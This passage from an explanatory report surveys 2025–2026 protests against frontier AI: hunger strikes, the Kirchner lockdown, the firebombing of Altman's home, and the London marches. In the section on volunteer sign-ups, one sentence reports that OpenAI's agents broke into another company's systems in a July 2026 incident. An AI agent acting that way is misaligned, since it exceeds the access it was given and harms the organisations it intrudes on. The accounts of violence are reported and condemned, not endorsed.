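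- OpenAI would probably have removed Reichstadter sooner, given Stop AI's earlier blockades there.
- Many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a man starving at the entrance would cause more argument inside the company. The commenter believed that such employees had been one of the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. The other was Amazon, a major investor.
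- Amodei often spoke in public about the dangers of AI, and would look inconsistent if he treated a striker badly.
- Anthropic's leaders were more likely than OpenAI's to agree to a meeting.
- A strike at one company would probably lead to strikes at others.

The last prediction came true within days, though if Trazzi wrote it he was also the person who made it come true.

In *Day 16 hunger strike*, an interview from the middle of his fast, Reichstadter cited the 1963 children's march in Birmingham, Alabama, as a precedent. Police arrested thousands of schoolchildren during the march, and he said it changed how the whole country saw segregation and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. The children filled the city's jails rather than fasting, and television showed police using dogs and fire hoses against them. Reichstadter did not have thousands of protesters with him, and Anthropic did nothing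 to him that would shock television viewers.

A hunger strike also shows only that the striker is sincere. People have gone hungry for mistaken causes, so it gives a stranger no reason to think he is right. It may lead people who already find the argument about extinction plausible to take it more seriously, but people who find the argument absurd may just conclude that the striker is unwell.

### Silence from the chief executives

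Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded to the protests, according to Morgan. Trazzi wrote on X that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed the letter on to Hassabis, and that "we can assume he's now read it". Hassabis may have read it, but the account rests on Trazzi's word, and Hassabis did not answer while the men were fasting.

Waite reports that several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to chat, and that one part-time researcher came outside during the interview because he thought the discussion was important. Many more walked past looking at the ground. Trazzi later said that DeepMind employees supported the protest internally. None of them appears to have endorsed his demand publicly, which would have put much more pressure on Hassabis than talking to the protesters did.

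The fasts involved only three people, but Business Insider, The Verge, Sky News, The Telegraph and Le Monde all covered them. Some of the coverage was unflattering. ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025), a post on a technology blog, quotes the Telegraph's headline, which called the strikers "Anti-AI Doom Prophets". But the Telegraph's article also reported that Hassabis and other technology leaders had themselves warned of the dangers, which was the point Sheremet had been trying to make.

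Reichstadter said in the day 16 interview that many passers-by immediately agreed that AI would end up killing everyone. People who stop to talk to a man on hunger strike are not a representative sample of San Francisco residents, and they could agree with him without having to do anything about it.

### Objections from inside the movement

Some of the strikers' sharpest critics shared their fear of AI. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, argued online that a hunger strike can be powerful only when the public already sees the demand as just and the target must either give in or look like a villain. He thought neither condition held. Most people had not yet heard why scientists worry about extinction, and he thought they would learn from a fast that someone was very frightened, but not why. He had talked to Reichstadter before the fast began and was unconvinced that there was a realistic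 plan behind it.

Samin also doubted Trazzi's demand, because the other companies would almost certainly not stop unless the US government made them, so a promise that depended on their stopping would change nothing directly. He would have preferred to ask DeepMind to call on the government to stop everyone. Another reader replied that the condition made the demand clever, because DeepMind would give up very little by agreeing and the movement would gain a great deal of publicity if it did.

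Another complaint is that hunger strikes are coercive. The striker in effect tells his target to give in or take the blame if he collapses, whether or not his demand is reasonable. If companies gave in to such threats, people with much worse demands could use them too. Trazzi replied that he had never portrayed Hassabis as a villain and was asking for something consistent with what Hassabis had already said about safety. Samin answered that the tactic makes its target look like a villain whatever the striker intends. But the charge of coercion is weak in Sheremet's case, because he had announced that he would go home within three weeks and Hassabis could simply wait, as he did.

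Sheremet's time limit made his fast safer but removed most of the leverage a hunger strike can have. In the Irish republican hunger strike of 1981, ten prisoners died after fasting for between 46 and 73 days. Trazzi's fast was far shorter, and he told Samin that he was watching his health and that medics near King's Cross were ready to help. Reichstadter took a much greater risk. A month without food can cause serious harm even with vitamins and salts, and starting to eat again is also dangerous, because sudden changes in blood chemistry can stop the heart.

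The hardest objection to answer is that other people might copy the hunger strikers. One reader of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI discuss how to do the most good, expected the fast to win attention mainly from people who already agreed. The reader also expected it to teach others in the same circles that harming themselves earned admiration, and reported the post to the moderators so that fewer people would see it.

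Trazzi's answers about medics and the length of the fast dealt with his own safety and did not address this worry. When Waite asked whether more people might put their bodies or freedom on the line, Trazzi said, "That's the goal." He also told young readers that the future was "probably shorter than you imagine". Under *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, Trazzi's appeal for money to make a film about the strike, one supporter wrote that people working on AI safety should feel supported in taking significant risks. Accepting some risk to prevent a catastrophe is reasonable, but a frightened 19-year-old is poorly placed to judge whether a particular fast will help, and the movement had very little evidence on that question.

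Another forum reader thought critics were too quick to call the tactic useless. This reader had reviewed research on large non-violent protests and concluded that they probably work, but doubted that the findings applied to hunger strikes. That doubt seems right, because a large protest shows politicians how many people care about an issue, while three men on hunger strike can only show how much they care.

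### From one company to all of them

Trazzi had promised Samin that they could judge later whether the fast had helped. In January 2026 he answered with a 22-minute documentary, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026). The film cost about $13,500 and drew 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time, so the average view lasted less than two minutes. About two weeks after its release, Hassabis said he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. Trazzi considers this the film's main result, but he has said he only assumes that the film reached Hassabis or the journalist who asked him the question.

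Trazzi continued to press his demand after the fast ended. He had told Business Insider that if enough company leaders publicly made the same promise, they could coordinate a worldwide pause. A promise from DeepMind alone could not achieve that, so in March 2026 his new campaign, Stop the AI Race, marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask their chief executives as well. Reichstadter joined the march, although he wanted the companies to stop whether or not their rivals did. Nearly 200 people took part, without the health risks of a hunger strike.

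The condition in the demand was easy to overlook. Trazzi had complained in London that many people thought he wanted AI development to stop the next day. Futurism similarly reported the March demand as a call for Amodei to commit to a pause, and left out the condition about other companies.

The next hunger striker, 22-year-old Elliot Callender, made eight demands, whereas Trazzi had made one. He began fasting outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the company first sold shares to the public. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he wanted Anthropic to stop using AI to improve itself, stop training and developing AI, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) adds that he would stop if any one of his demands was met. Some were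 far easier to meet than others, such as warning users that AI might kill everyone, which Anthropic could have quickly done on its website.

Callender was also more open about the threat. He told reporters that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go beyond 40 days, and planned to target OpenAI next, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. Another protester joined him in the first days, and several people skipped Thanksgiving dinner in solidarity. Pho (2026) reported on the fast in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* on 2 December, which was Callender's tenth day and put his fortieth on New Year's Day.

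## Threats and violence around the movement

Two cases have linked the campaign against frontier AI to violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared an attack by Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. No attack came, and Kirchner disappeared. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan who had posted on the chat servers of two protest groups. Both groups say he was never a member.

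### The dispute inside Stop AI

Kirchner, who was 27, had studied neuroscience and worked as an electrical engineering technician before moving from Seattle to the Bay Area to found Stop AI. He apparently thought the group was giving up its more radical message under its new leader, Matthew Hall.

According to Morgan, Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting in November 2025, then came back and asked for access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner hit him several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner also told him, "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner doesn't appear to have given his own account in public, but Stop AI says he accepted responsibility later that day and agreed to acknowledge what he had done.

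Stop AI expelled him and told police that he might be a danger to AI developers. Members were still in contact with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November. The next morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked, with no sign of him, and alerted security staff at the main American AI companies.

### The lockdown of 21 November

Shortly before 11 a.m. that Friday, San Francisco police received an emergency call about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. WIRED found the call in data from Citizen, a crime-tracking app. A speaker on an archived police radio recording named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. Police did not immediately answer WIRED's questions, and the report was unconfirmed.

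OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. Its communications team wrote in an internal message that the man had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The team circulated three photographs of him and told staff to remove their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

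Stop AI published its account the next day. It said Kirchner's behaviour had made the man he assaulted fear that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. But the group said it had not believed that he had a weapon or any means of getting one, and that it knew of no specific threat.

The three accounts disagree about whether Kirchner threatened anyone at OpenAI. KQED reports that the authorities believed he had. According to Morgan, Stop AI's call to the police led to the lockdown, but the group says it knew of no such threat. People passing on the warning may have turned a fear that he might get a weapon into a report that he had bought one. Police may also have had information that they never released.

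A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner on the day of the lockdown because he had missed a court hearing, so the warrant is not evidence that he threatened anyone. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged him over the assault or the alleged threats.

Kirchner's bicycle and camping gear were missing from his house, which suggests he left on purpose. Friends told reporters he had been under great stress and had become consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. Wynd Kaufmyn told Morgan that Kirchner had seemed very depressed but was guarded when she wanted to help. He was still missing in July 2026.

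### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, a man threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco's Russian Hill district. It set fire to an outer gate, and security staff put out the fire. Less than an hour later, authorities say, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away, tried to break its glass doors and threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Moreno-Gama there. Nobody was hurt, and officials have not said whether Altman was at home.

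Moreno-Gama worked part-time at a pizzeria in Spring, a suburb of Houston. Federal prosecutors allege he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that police found him with a document headed "Your Last Warning", in which he called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. Prosecutors say he also admitted in it to trying to kill Altman. He wrote of humanity's "impending extinction", according to court filings quoted in AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

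If prosecutors have described the document accurately, the fear of extinction from AI was his stated motive. He faces two sets of charges:

- The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). District Attorney Brooke Jenkins says the two intended victims were Altman and a security guard. The penalties range from 19 years to life in prison.
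- The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, with a sentence of five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, with a maximum of ten. Federal law classes incendiary bombs as firearms, so the second charge may refer to the device rather than a gun.

His lawyer, Diamond Ward, disputes the most serious charges. At his first court appearance, she called the case a "property crime, at best", according to The Indian Express's *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home*, and accused prosecutors of exploiting a young man's mental illness to please a billionaire. Jenkins replied that she would have brought the same case whoever the victim was. The document is important evidence because attempted murder in California requires an intent to kill, and the damage to the gate does not show what whoever damaged it intended.

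Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. On 8 July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends the prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). She also said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

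Police were also trying to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the woman may have known nothing of any plan.

### His links to PauseAI and Stop AI

Both groups told Fortune (2026) that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. Neither the US Attorney nor the District Attorney mentioned a protest group when announcing the charges. But he had spent time in both groups' online forums.

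In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI says the suspect had no role in the group but joined its public Discord chat server about two years before the attack. He posted 34 messages there. A moderator warned him once, and he was later banned.

Months before the attack, a journalist at The Free Press had come across his posts on Stop AI's server, where he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The journalist thought the posts suggested that he believed the time for violence had come. In one, he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. He also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast on AI, according to KRDO, an American television station. He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in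 2024.

Ward described him as someone who had publicly argued for peaceful measures against AI. That could be true despite his remarks about violence. It isn't clear whether anyone who read those remarks reported them to the police.

None of this shows that either group encouraged the attack. Anyone can join a public server, and a person considering violence over AI might well look for others who share his fears. This means the groups' moderators sometimes have a chance to notice such a person early.

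### Two cases with weaker links

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over possible gunfire in Russian Hill, and some commentators took it for a second attack on Altman. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) reports that a car had driven past a home there at about 3 a.m. The charge was negligent discharge of a gun, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had nothing to do with Altman. It therefore shouldn't be counted as an attack on an AI executive.

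AI also comes up in a much larger case, an alleged plot to kill federal officials at a martial arts event at the White House on 14 June 2026. In CBS News' *California man indicted following probe into threats against White House UFC event*, an FBI agent says people in a group chat also discussed attacks on AI data centres, satellite facilities and a technology company in California. The report does not mention AI protest groups or fear of extinction. AI sites seem to have been a few targets among many for people who mainly opposed the government.

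### Rules against violence

PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about breaking the law, but both reject violence. PauseAI US has its volunteers sign a commitment to non-violence, and Stop AI says it wishes no harm to anyone, including the people who develop superintelligence.

After the lockdown, PauseAI US described how it applies its rules at protests. Organisers plan each protest with the authorities and any on-site security staff. They check signs and reject any that someone could take as suggesting violence, including pictures of blood. They also forbid figurative language that might sound like a threat, and one volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the pavement.

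PauseAI US also acknowledged that it had organised a lawful protest outside OpenAI with Kirchner in February 2024, when he was campaigning under the name "No AGI" and had not yet co-founded Stop AI. He followed the rules that day, but following a code of conduct at one protest does not show what a participant will do almost two years later.

Stop AI put other people's safety ahead of its reputation by warning the police and the companies about its own co-founder, Kirchner. Its public statement was less careful. It ended by telling Kirchner that he had not yet "crossed a line you can't come back from", followed by "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum thought the slogan inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid that Kirchner might attack them, and said that his work on AI had to be over. Another took the remark about a line to mean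 only that he had not seriously hurt anyone.

Stop AI has since tried to take better care of its members, and Kaufmyn told Morgan that activists from Extinction Rebellion were mentoring the group. Its last public event of 2025 was a vigil outside San Francisco's City Hall, where members prayed for the protection of every human life, including those of people who work at AI companies.

Other organisations responded to the attack on Altman within days. PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and wished Altman and his family safety. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), which the institute published the same day.

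### Whether warnings of extinction invite violence

Jenkins blamed the attack partly on the way people talk about AI, telling reporters that the country should reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about the technology (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The reasoning is that someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone, and that lawful protest has failed to stop them, may conclude that killing an executive is justified. Most people who believe the warnings would never do so, but one person is enough to carry out an attack.

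Altman made a similar complaint but directed it partly at journalists. In a blog post after the attack, he shared a photograph of his husband and son and suggested that a critical New Yorker profile might have contributed to it, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). He also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Prosecutors have not linked the article to the attack.

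Altman also called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replied that AI executives had themselves spent a decade describing AI as a threat to human existence. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If the claim is incendiary, the companies have spread it to far more people than Stop AI has. But protesters usually add that the danger is imminent and that named executives are to blame, and those added claims are more likely to make someone think of violence.

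Some of the movement's members share this concern. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked other activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Kaufmyn said she wanted to be honest about the stakes without making the message "all doom", although she had spoken of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years.

Campaigners have good reason not to drop their warnings altogether, because if the risk of extinction is real, people need to hear about it. The possibility that a listener will react violently does not change whether it is real. But campaigners can avoid claiming more certainty than they have. Stop AI once put the chance of extinction above 99% on very weak grounds, and a frightened person who believes that figure may feel he has nothing to lose.

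Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that the cause lies mostly outside the debate about AI, because violence and threats against both Republicans and Democrats have become more common. He was most scared by the ordinary Instagram users who cheered the attack on and seemed to have no interest in extinction risk.

His argument can explain why attacks on public figures have become more likely, but not why someone would choose Altman. Similarly, psychosis might explain why Moreno-Gama acted, if he did, while the ideas he had read about AI might explain his choice of target. Ward's account of Moreno-Gama's illness and Jenkins's complaint about rhetoric could therefore both be partly right.

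Two cases are far too few to measure how much the warnings contribute to violence. More than 70,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, and prosecutors have so far accused one man of attacking an AI executive because he feared AI would cause human extinction. Such violence is evidently rare, but nobody knows whether milder language would have prevented this attack.

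Violence would also undermine the groups' goals. A company can replace a chief executive who is killed, but a lasting pause or ban requires governments to pass laws and sign treaties. After the attack, Craig Missakian, the US Attorney in San Francisco, said he would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy. Officials who see the movement as a security threat will be less willing to meet its lawful members or adopt their demands.

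## Marches in London and other European cities

In Britain, opponents of frontier AI have mostly protested lawfully, and some politicians have been willing to work with them. More than 60 politicians signed an open letter that PauseAI UK wrote in 2025. The group's London protests grew from a few dozen people in June 2025 to about 300 in February 2026, partly because it had allied with Pull the Plug, a group that worries more about what AI is already doing than about extinction.

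### The missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 30 June 2025 PauseAI members staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's offices in Handyside Street, near King's Cross station. They accused the company of breaking a promise made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Google, OpenAI and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to explain whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped to test them.

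Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) brought the omission to wider attention two weeks later. The company published a short report on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them. A Google executive had explained the delay by calling the release "experimental", but by then, according to TIME, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

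PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* argues that the late report violated the spirit of the commitments, and that Google explicitly broke them by refusing to tell reporters whether any government had tested the model. The second complaint is stronger, because the companies had promised to provide that information but had not agreed on a timetable for reports. PauseAI (2025) asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set dates for future safety reports, and to name each model's testers. These demands fell far short of a pause, which PauseAI still described as its ultimate goal.

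PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet. Its event page listed 100 people as going, but Transformer later put the turnout at just a few dozen. About 60 volunteers from around the world had come to London that month for PauseAI's first conference, and they may have made up much of the crowd. One protester had flown in from Philadelphia. Even so, the group had grown since its first protest in the area two years earlier, which Loubser recalls in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* as consisting of two men.

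DeepMind told Loubser that it was committed to developing AI safely and would "continue to evolve" its testing and reporting. It did not say who had tested the model until two months later, after 60 members of both houses of Parliament had signed PauseAI UK's letter accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes a company spokesperson who said it was keeping its commitments. But the company also told TIME that only after the release had it shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models.

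That was not necessarily a breach, because the companies had promised to explain any outside testing but not to have a government test every model first. Still, the public had the model before the government's experts could check it. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, acknowledged that other companies had similar lapses and told TIME that his group had focused on Google because it was nearby.

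### The march of 28 February 2026

The march began outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road and went to King's Cross and along York Way. It stopped at the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. The sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, advertised free food and a discussion afterwards at St George the Martyr, a church in Bloomsbury.

The organisers and their allies gave very different crowd figures:

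- PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers.
- Transformer reported an estimate of 300 at the peak.
- Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day, including people at the church.
- Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), by one of the group's volunteers, claimed "thousands".
- Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a hostile column in the Spectator, put the opening rally at 100.

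About 300 is the most credible figure. PauseAI had an incentive to report a higher number if it could, and Evans described only the rally at the start, so more people may have joined later. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 could also be right, since it covers more of the day, but no evidence supports the figure of thousands.

The organisers had different demands. PauseAI wanted the chief executive of every AI company to support a "pause in principle". Its proposal closely resembled the conditional pause Michaël Trazzi had asked for during his fast outside DeepMind, but added independent auditors to check that every developer had stopped. PauseAI said Demis Hassabis had already agreed, and it now wanted Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to do the same.

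Pull the Plug wanted binding citizens' assemblies to decide how Britain uses AI. In these assemblies, ordinary people chosen by lot to reflect the population hear from experts and then vote on recommendations. The group says on its website that it is "not pulling the plug on AI", only on a handful of billionaires who make decisions for everyone else. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the coalition jointly asked the British government to back the assemblies and carry out their decisions, strengthen safeguards on advanced AI, and support a global pause on frontier research.

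The speeches were just as mixed. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, and its organising director, Irina Tavera, also warned about autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke mainly about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. A speaker outside DeepMind said that automation would require more fossil fuels and nuclear power, and Evans reports that the crowd booed both.

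PauseAI had planned the march with the police and advertised it as legal and suitable for families. According to Evans, it still blocked three lanes of traffic near Euston Road and, for a few minutes, held up an ambulance that had its sirens on. The obstruction put no pressure on the companies and made it easy for a critic to fault the march.

The event ended with a practice assembly organised by a group called Assemble. Real Media's *Pull The Plug* says dozens of people took part and worked out a strategy for Pull the Plug to promote. This was a reasonable way to keep marchers involved, but the participants had chosen to attend a protest against AI companies, so their views can't be taken as representative of the British public.

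### What the two sides gain and risk

PauseAI UK sees benefits in allying with people who have other worries about AI. It says many of them will find job losses or killer robots easier to picture than extinction, and that these concerns are a stepping stone to the larger one. An illustrator who marched because companies had trained models on her drawings would also have heard speeches about human extinction. PauseAI UK says a large fraction of its members had never campaigned before, so it can also learn from experienced allies such as Frieda Lurken, co-founder of Pull the Plug.

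Pull the Plug was only a few months old, and PauseAI UK brought it contacts among politicians and scientists. In December 2025 PauseAI UK had helped organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety and drafted some of the speeches. Pull the Plug had more to offer online. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes the group as a leading example of campaigners turning anger on social media into organised action. "Slop" is a common word for low-quality text, images and video that people generate with AI and post in bulk.

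But a victory for one group might do little for the other. A pause would leave today's models in use, so people could still make deepfakes and employers could still replace illustrators. Strict laws on deepfakes and copyright would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Citizens' assemblies could divide the allies more sharply. An assembly might hear all the evidence about extinction and still decide against a pause. If its decisions were binding, PauseAI would have helped create a body with the authority to reject PauseAI's central demand. PauseAI's leaders may expect ordinary citizens to agree with them, and many polls show support for slower development, but those polls don't measure what people would decide after several weekends of hearing about AI's benefits as well as its risks.

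The alliance also makes it harder for PauseAI UK to appear politically neutral. The group says it stays "strictly non-partisan" and concentrates on a single issue. But Extinction Rebellion UK's volunteer said the march was closely aligned with her group's demands, and she linked it to climate, racial and migrant justice. A conservative who fears superintelligence, or an engineer who likes nuclear power, might have felt out of place in King's Cross, and PauseAI needs people like them if it wants support from every party.

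A marcher writing as sayyesdono complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that speakers hyped AI as a transformative technology even as they warned against it, and thought such "doomer" talk was the worst possible basis for a popular movement. The marcher also thought PauseAI's message was helping AI companies, which makes this disagreement harder to manage than a difference in priorities.

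PauseAI UK called the march a great success and said that the two groups had turned out in equal numbers, but did not explain how it knew. It has kept its own identity as a movement about future AI, and believes its name helps protect it from pressure to weaken its demands. It has also started campaigning for a law that would make AI developers liable for the harm their systems cause, which could suit both groups. Someone who had lost money to a deepfake scam could use such a law, and a company that expected to pay for a disaster would have more reason to test its models before release.

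### What "anti-AI" can mean

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that slogans against AI have no clear target. Sasha Luccioni studies AI's environmental effects, and Travis LaCroix is at Durham University. They identify three problems with the term:

- People use "AI" for individual models, applications, data centres and imaginary future machines, and often switch between them without noticing.
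- Nobody has an agreed test for what counts as AI.
- The systems that people call AI may have little in common beyond the name.

The label "anti-AI" covers protesters with different aims, as their placards show. Luccioni and LaCroix mention posters of killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. A marcher holding one of these might want to ban a weapon, restrict the police or stop a building project. Someone else might refuse to look at generated pictures but have no objection to software that finds tumours. The label's breadth helps to draw large crowds, but it also makes the label nearly useless for drafting a law.

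This criticism applies less to PauseAI's main demand than to the slogans around it. Governments could use computing power to define which models a pause covers, although any threshold would need regular revision. The criticism applies more to Pull the Plug's demand, because an assembly on "AI" would first have to decide whether it was discussing chatbots, facial recognition or the software that sorts benefit claims.

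Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that warnings of extinction help the AI companies, because investors will want a share of any product powerful enough to end civilisation. They add that public debate about a hypothetical escape from human control pushes aside complaints about energy, water, labour and stolen creative work. On this view, the half of the London coalition that warned of extinction was unintentionally promoting the companies while protesting outside their offices.

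However, a warning can be good for business and still be true. Many researchers with no AI product to sell have given the same warning, including Stuart Russell, who met PauseAI that week. The companies would also lose a great deal from the pause that the marchers wanted, since investors who expected one would have less reason to fund the next generation of data centres.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Their survey experiments, published in 2025, involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured individuals' opinions shortly after reading, so they can't rule out that politicians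 or journalists with limited time neglect one subject for the other. But they weaken the idea that the two groups in London were competing for a fixed amount of public concern.

### Direct action and a second march in late 2026

Pull the Plug became more confrontational during 2026. *Pull the plug*, an English-language feature copied on the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva, reports that the group had about 300 members by October 2026, mostly aged 20 to 40. In September, a member climbed on a chair at an AI conference and gave a speech that drew 153,000 likes on Instagram. Around the start of October, activists unfurled a banner at an industry dinner in a London hotel where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking, and shouted until people at the event wrestled them out. Hundreds of protesters also rallied outside the London headquarters of Palantir, a company that sells data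 software to governments and armies.

These tactics could strain the alliance, because PauseAI forbids its volunteers to break the law and entering a private event in England to disrupt it may be aggravated trespass. Pull the Plug's organisers say their funding comes from an anonymous person who works in the AI industry, an awkward source for a group that objects to a few rich people controlling AI. There is no evidence that the donor influences the group, but outsiders cannot check.

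PauseAI was also gaining volunteers, with about 100 signing up each week after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The number rose to 681 in the September week when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI organised protests in London, Paris and Berlin that week. Filling in a form takes far less effort than marching, so the sign-up figures are better evidence of alarm than of a larger movement.

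PauseAI UK marched through London again on the weekend of 21–22 November. A report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, carried by Yeni Şafak, described a crowd of "hundreds" but gave neither the exact day nor the route. It quoted three marchers but none of the official speakers. The organisers demanded a pause in the development of advanced AI and tighter regulation, but the report doesn't specify which laws they wanted from the British government. Earlier in the year, PauseAI UK had campaigned for the liability law and for a way to notify the AI Security Institute of cyberattacks that use AI in new ways, so these may have been among its requests.

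All three marchers interviewed, aged 24, 33 and 60, talked about extinction. One of them, Chris, called for an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems and treated cyber security as an important but separate problem. The report names PauseAI UK as the only organiser. The marchers' concerns may have been more uniform than in February because Pull the Plug was less involved, but three interviews are too few to establish that.

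The crowd figure of "hundreds" is too vague to test PauseAI UK's prediction about growth. The group says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. On that trend, February's 300 marchers should have become about 700 by late November. The group had separately hoped for a protest at least twice as large as February's. "Hundreds" could mean 250, which would be fewer than in February, or 800, which would beat both targets.

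Some of the earlier growth also came from marching with another group. If PauseAI UK is right that its supporters made up half of the February crowd, it brought about 150 people. Its plan for a mass movement ends with a million people marching on Westminster. Even if attendance kept doubling every seven months from 300, reaching a million would take nearly seven years, and many of its members think humanity has less time than that. The group therefore expects a serious but survivable AI disaster to draw people to protests much faster. It can prepare for such a disaster but can't plan when one will happen, and an angry public might demand something other than a pause.

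### Anti-Tech Resistance in France

The French movement Anti-Tech Resistance (ATR), founded in 2022, has much more radical aims than PauseAI or Pull the Plug. It wants to destroy the whole technological system that has developed since the Industrial Revolution and return to pre-industrial life. It draws on the writings of Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. ATR says it operates openly, and its known protests have not involved attacks on people.

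In November 2024 members of ATR blockaded a cyber security conference in Rennes because of the event's links to military and civilian AI. Before the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, ATR held a counter-summit and disrupted a rival one organised by the writer Éric Sadin. It objected to the presence of the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, whom it considered a supporter of AI, and she cancelled her talk. In April 2025 ATR disrupted ChangeNow, an environmental summit, and that September it joined the wider French protests under the slogan "Bloquons tout" ("Let's block everything").

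ATR and PauseAI both oppose superintelligence but agree on little else. PauseAI wants an international agency to decide when companies can safely build more powerful systems, and it hopes that people will eventually share the benefits. ATR thinks nobody can reform or control technology, so it would see even a safe superintelligence as part of the problem. Its position would also mean giving up the medicines and fertilisers that keep billions of people alive, whereas even Stop AI would leave most modern technology in place.

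Left-wing and environmental groups in France have attacked ATR as reactionary. Most accounts of its protests come from ATR itself, so it is hard to judge how many people take part.

Other French protests have only a loose connection to frontier AI. In 2026 students blockaded secondary schools, with support from parents, teachers and unions. The students were protesting mainly about long hours, understaffing and dilapidated buildings. They also objected to Parcoursup, the university applications platform, whose algorithms are unrelated to the models that OpenAI or DeepMind build. Luccioni and LaCroix contrast the shortage of money for schools with the large sums going into data centres.

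### Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland

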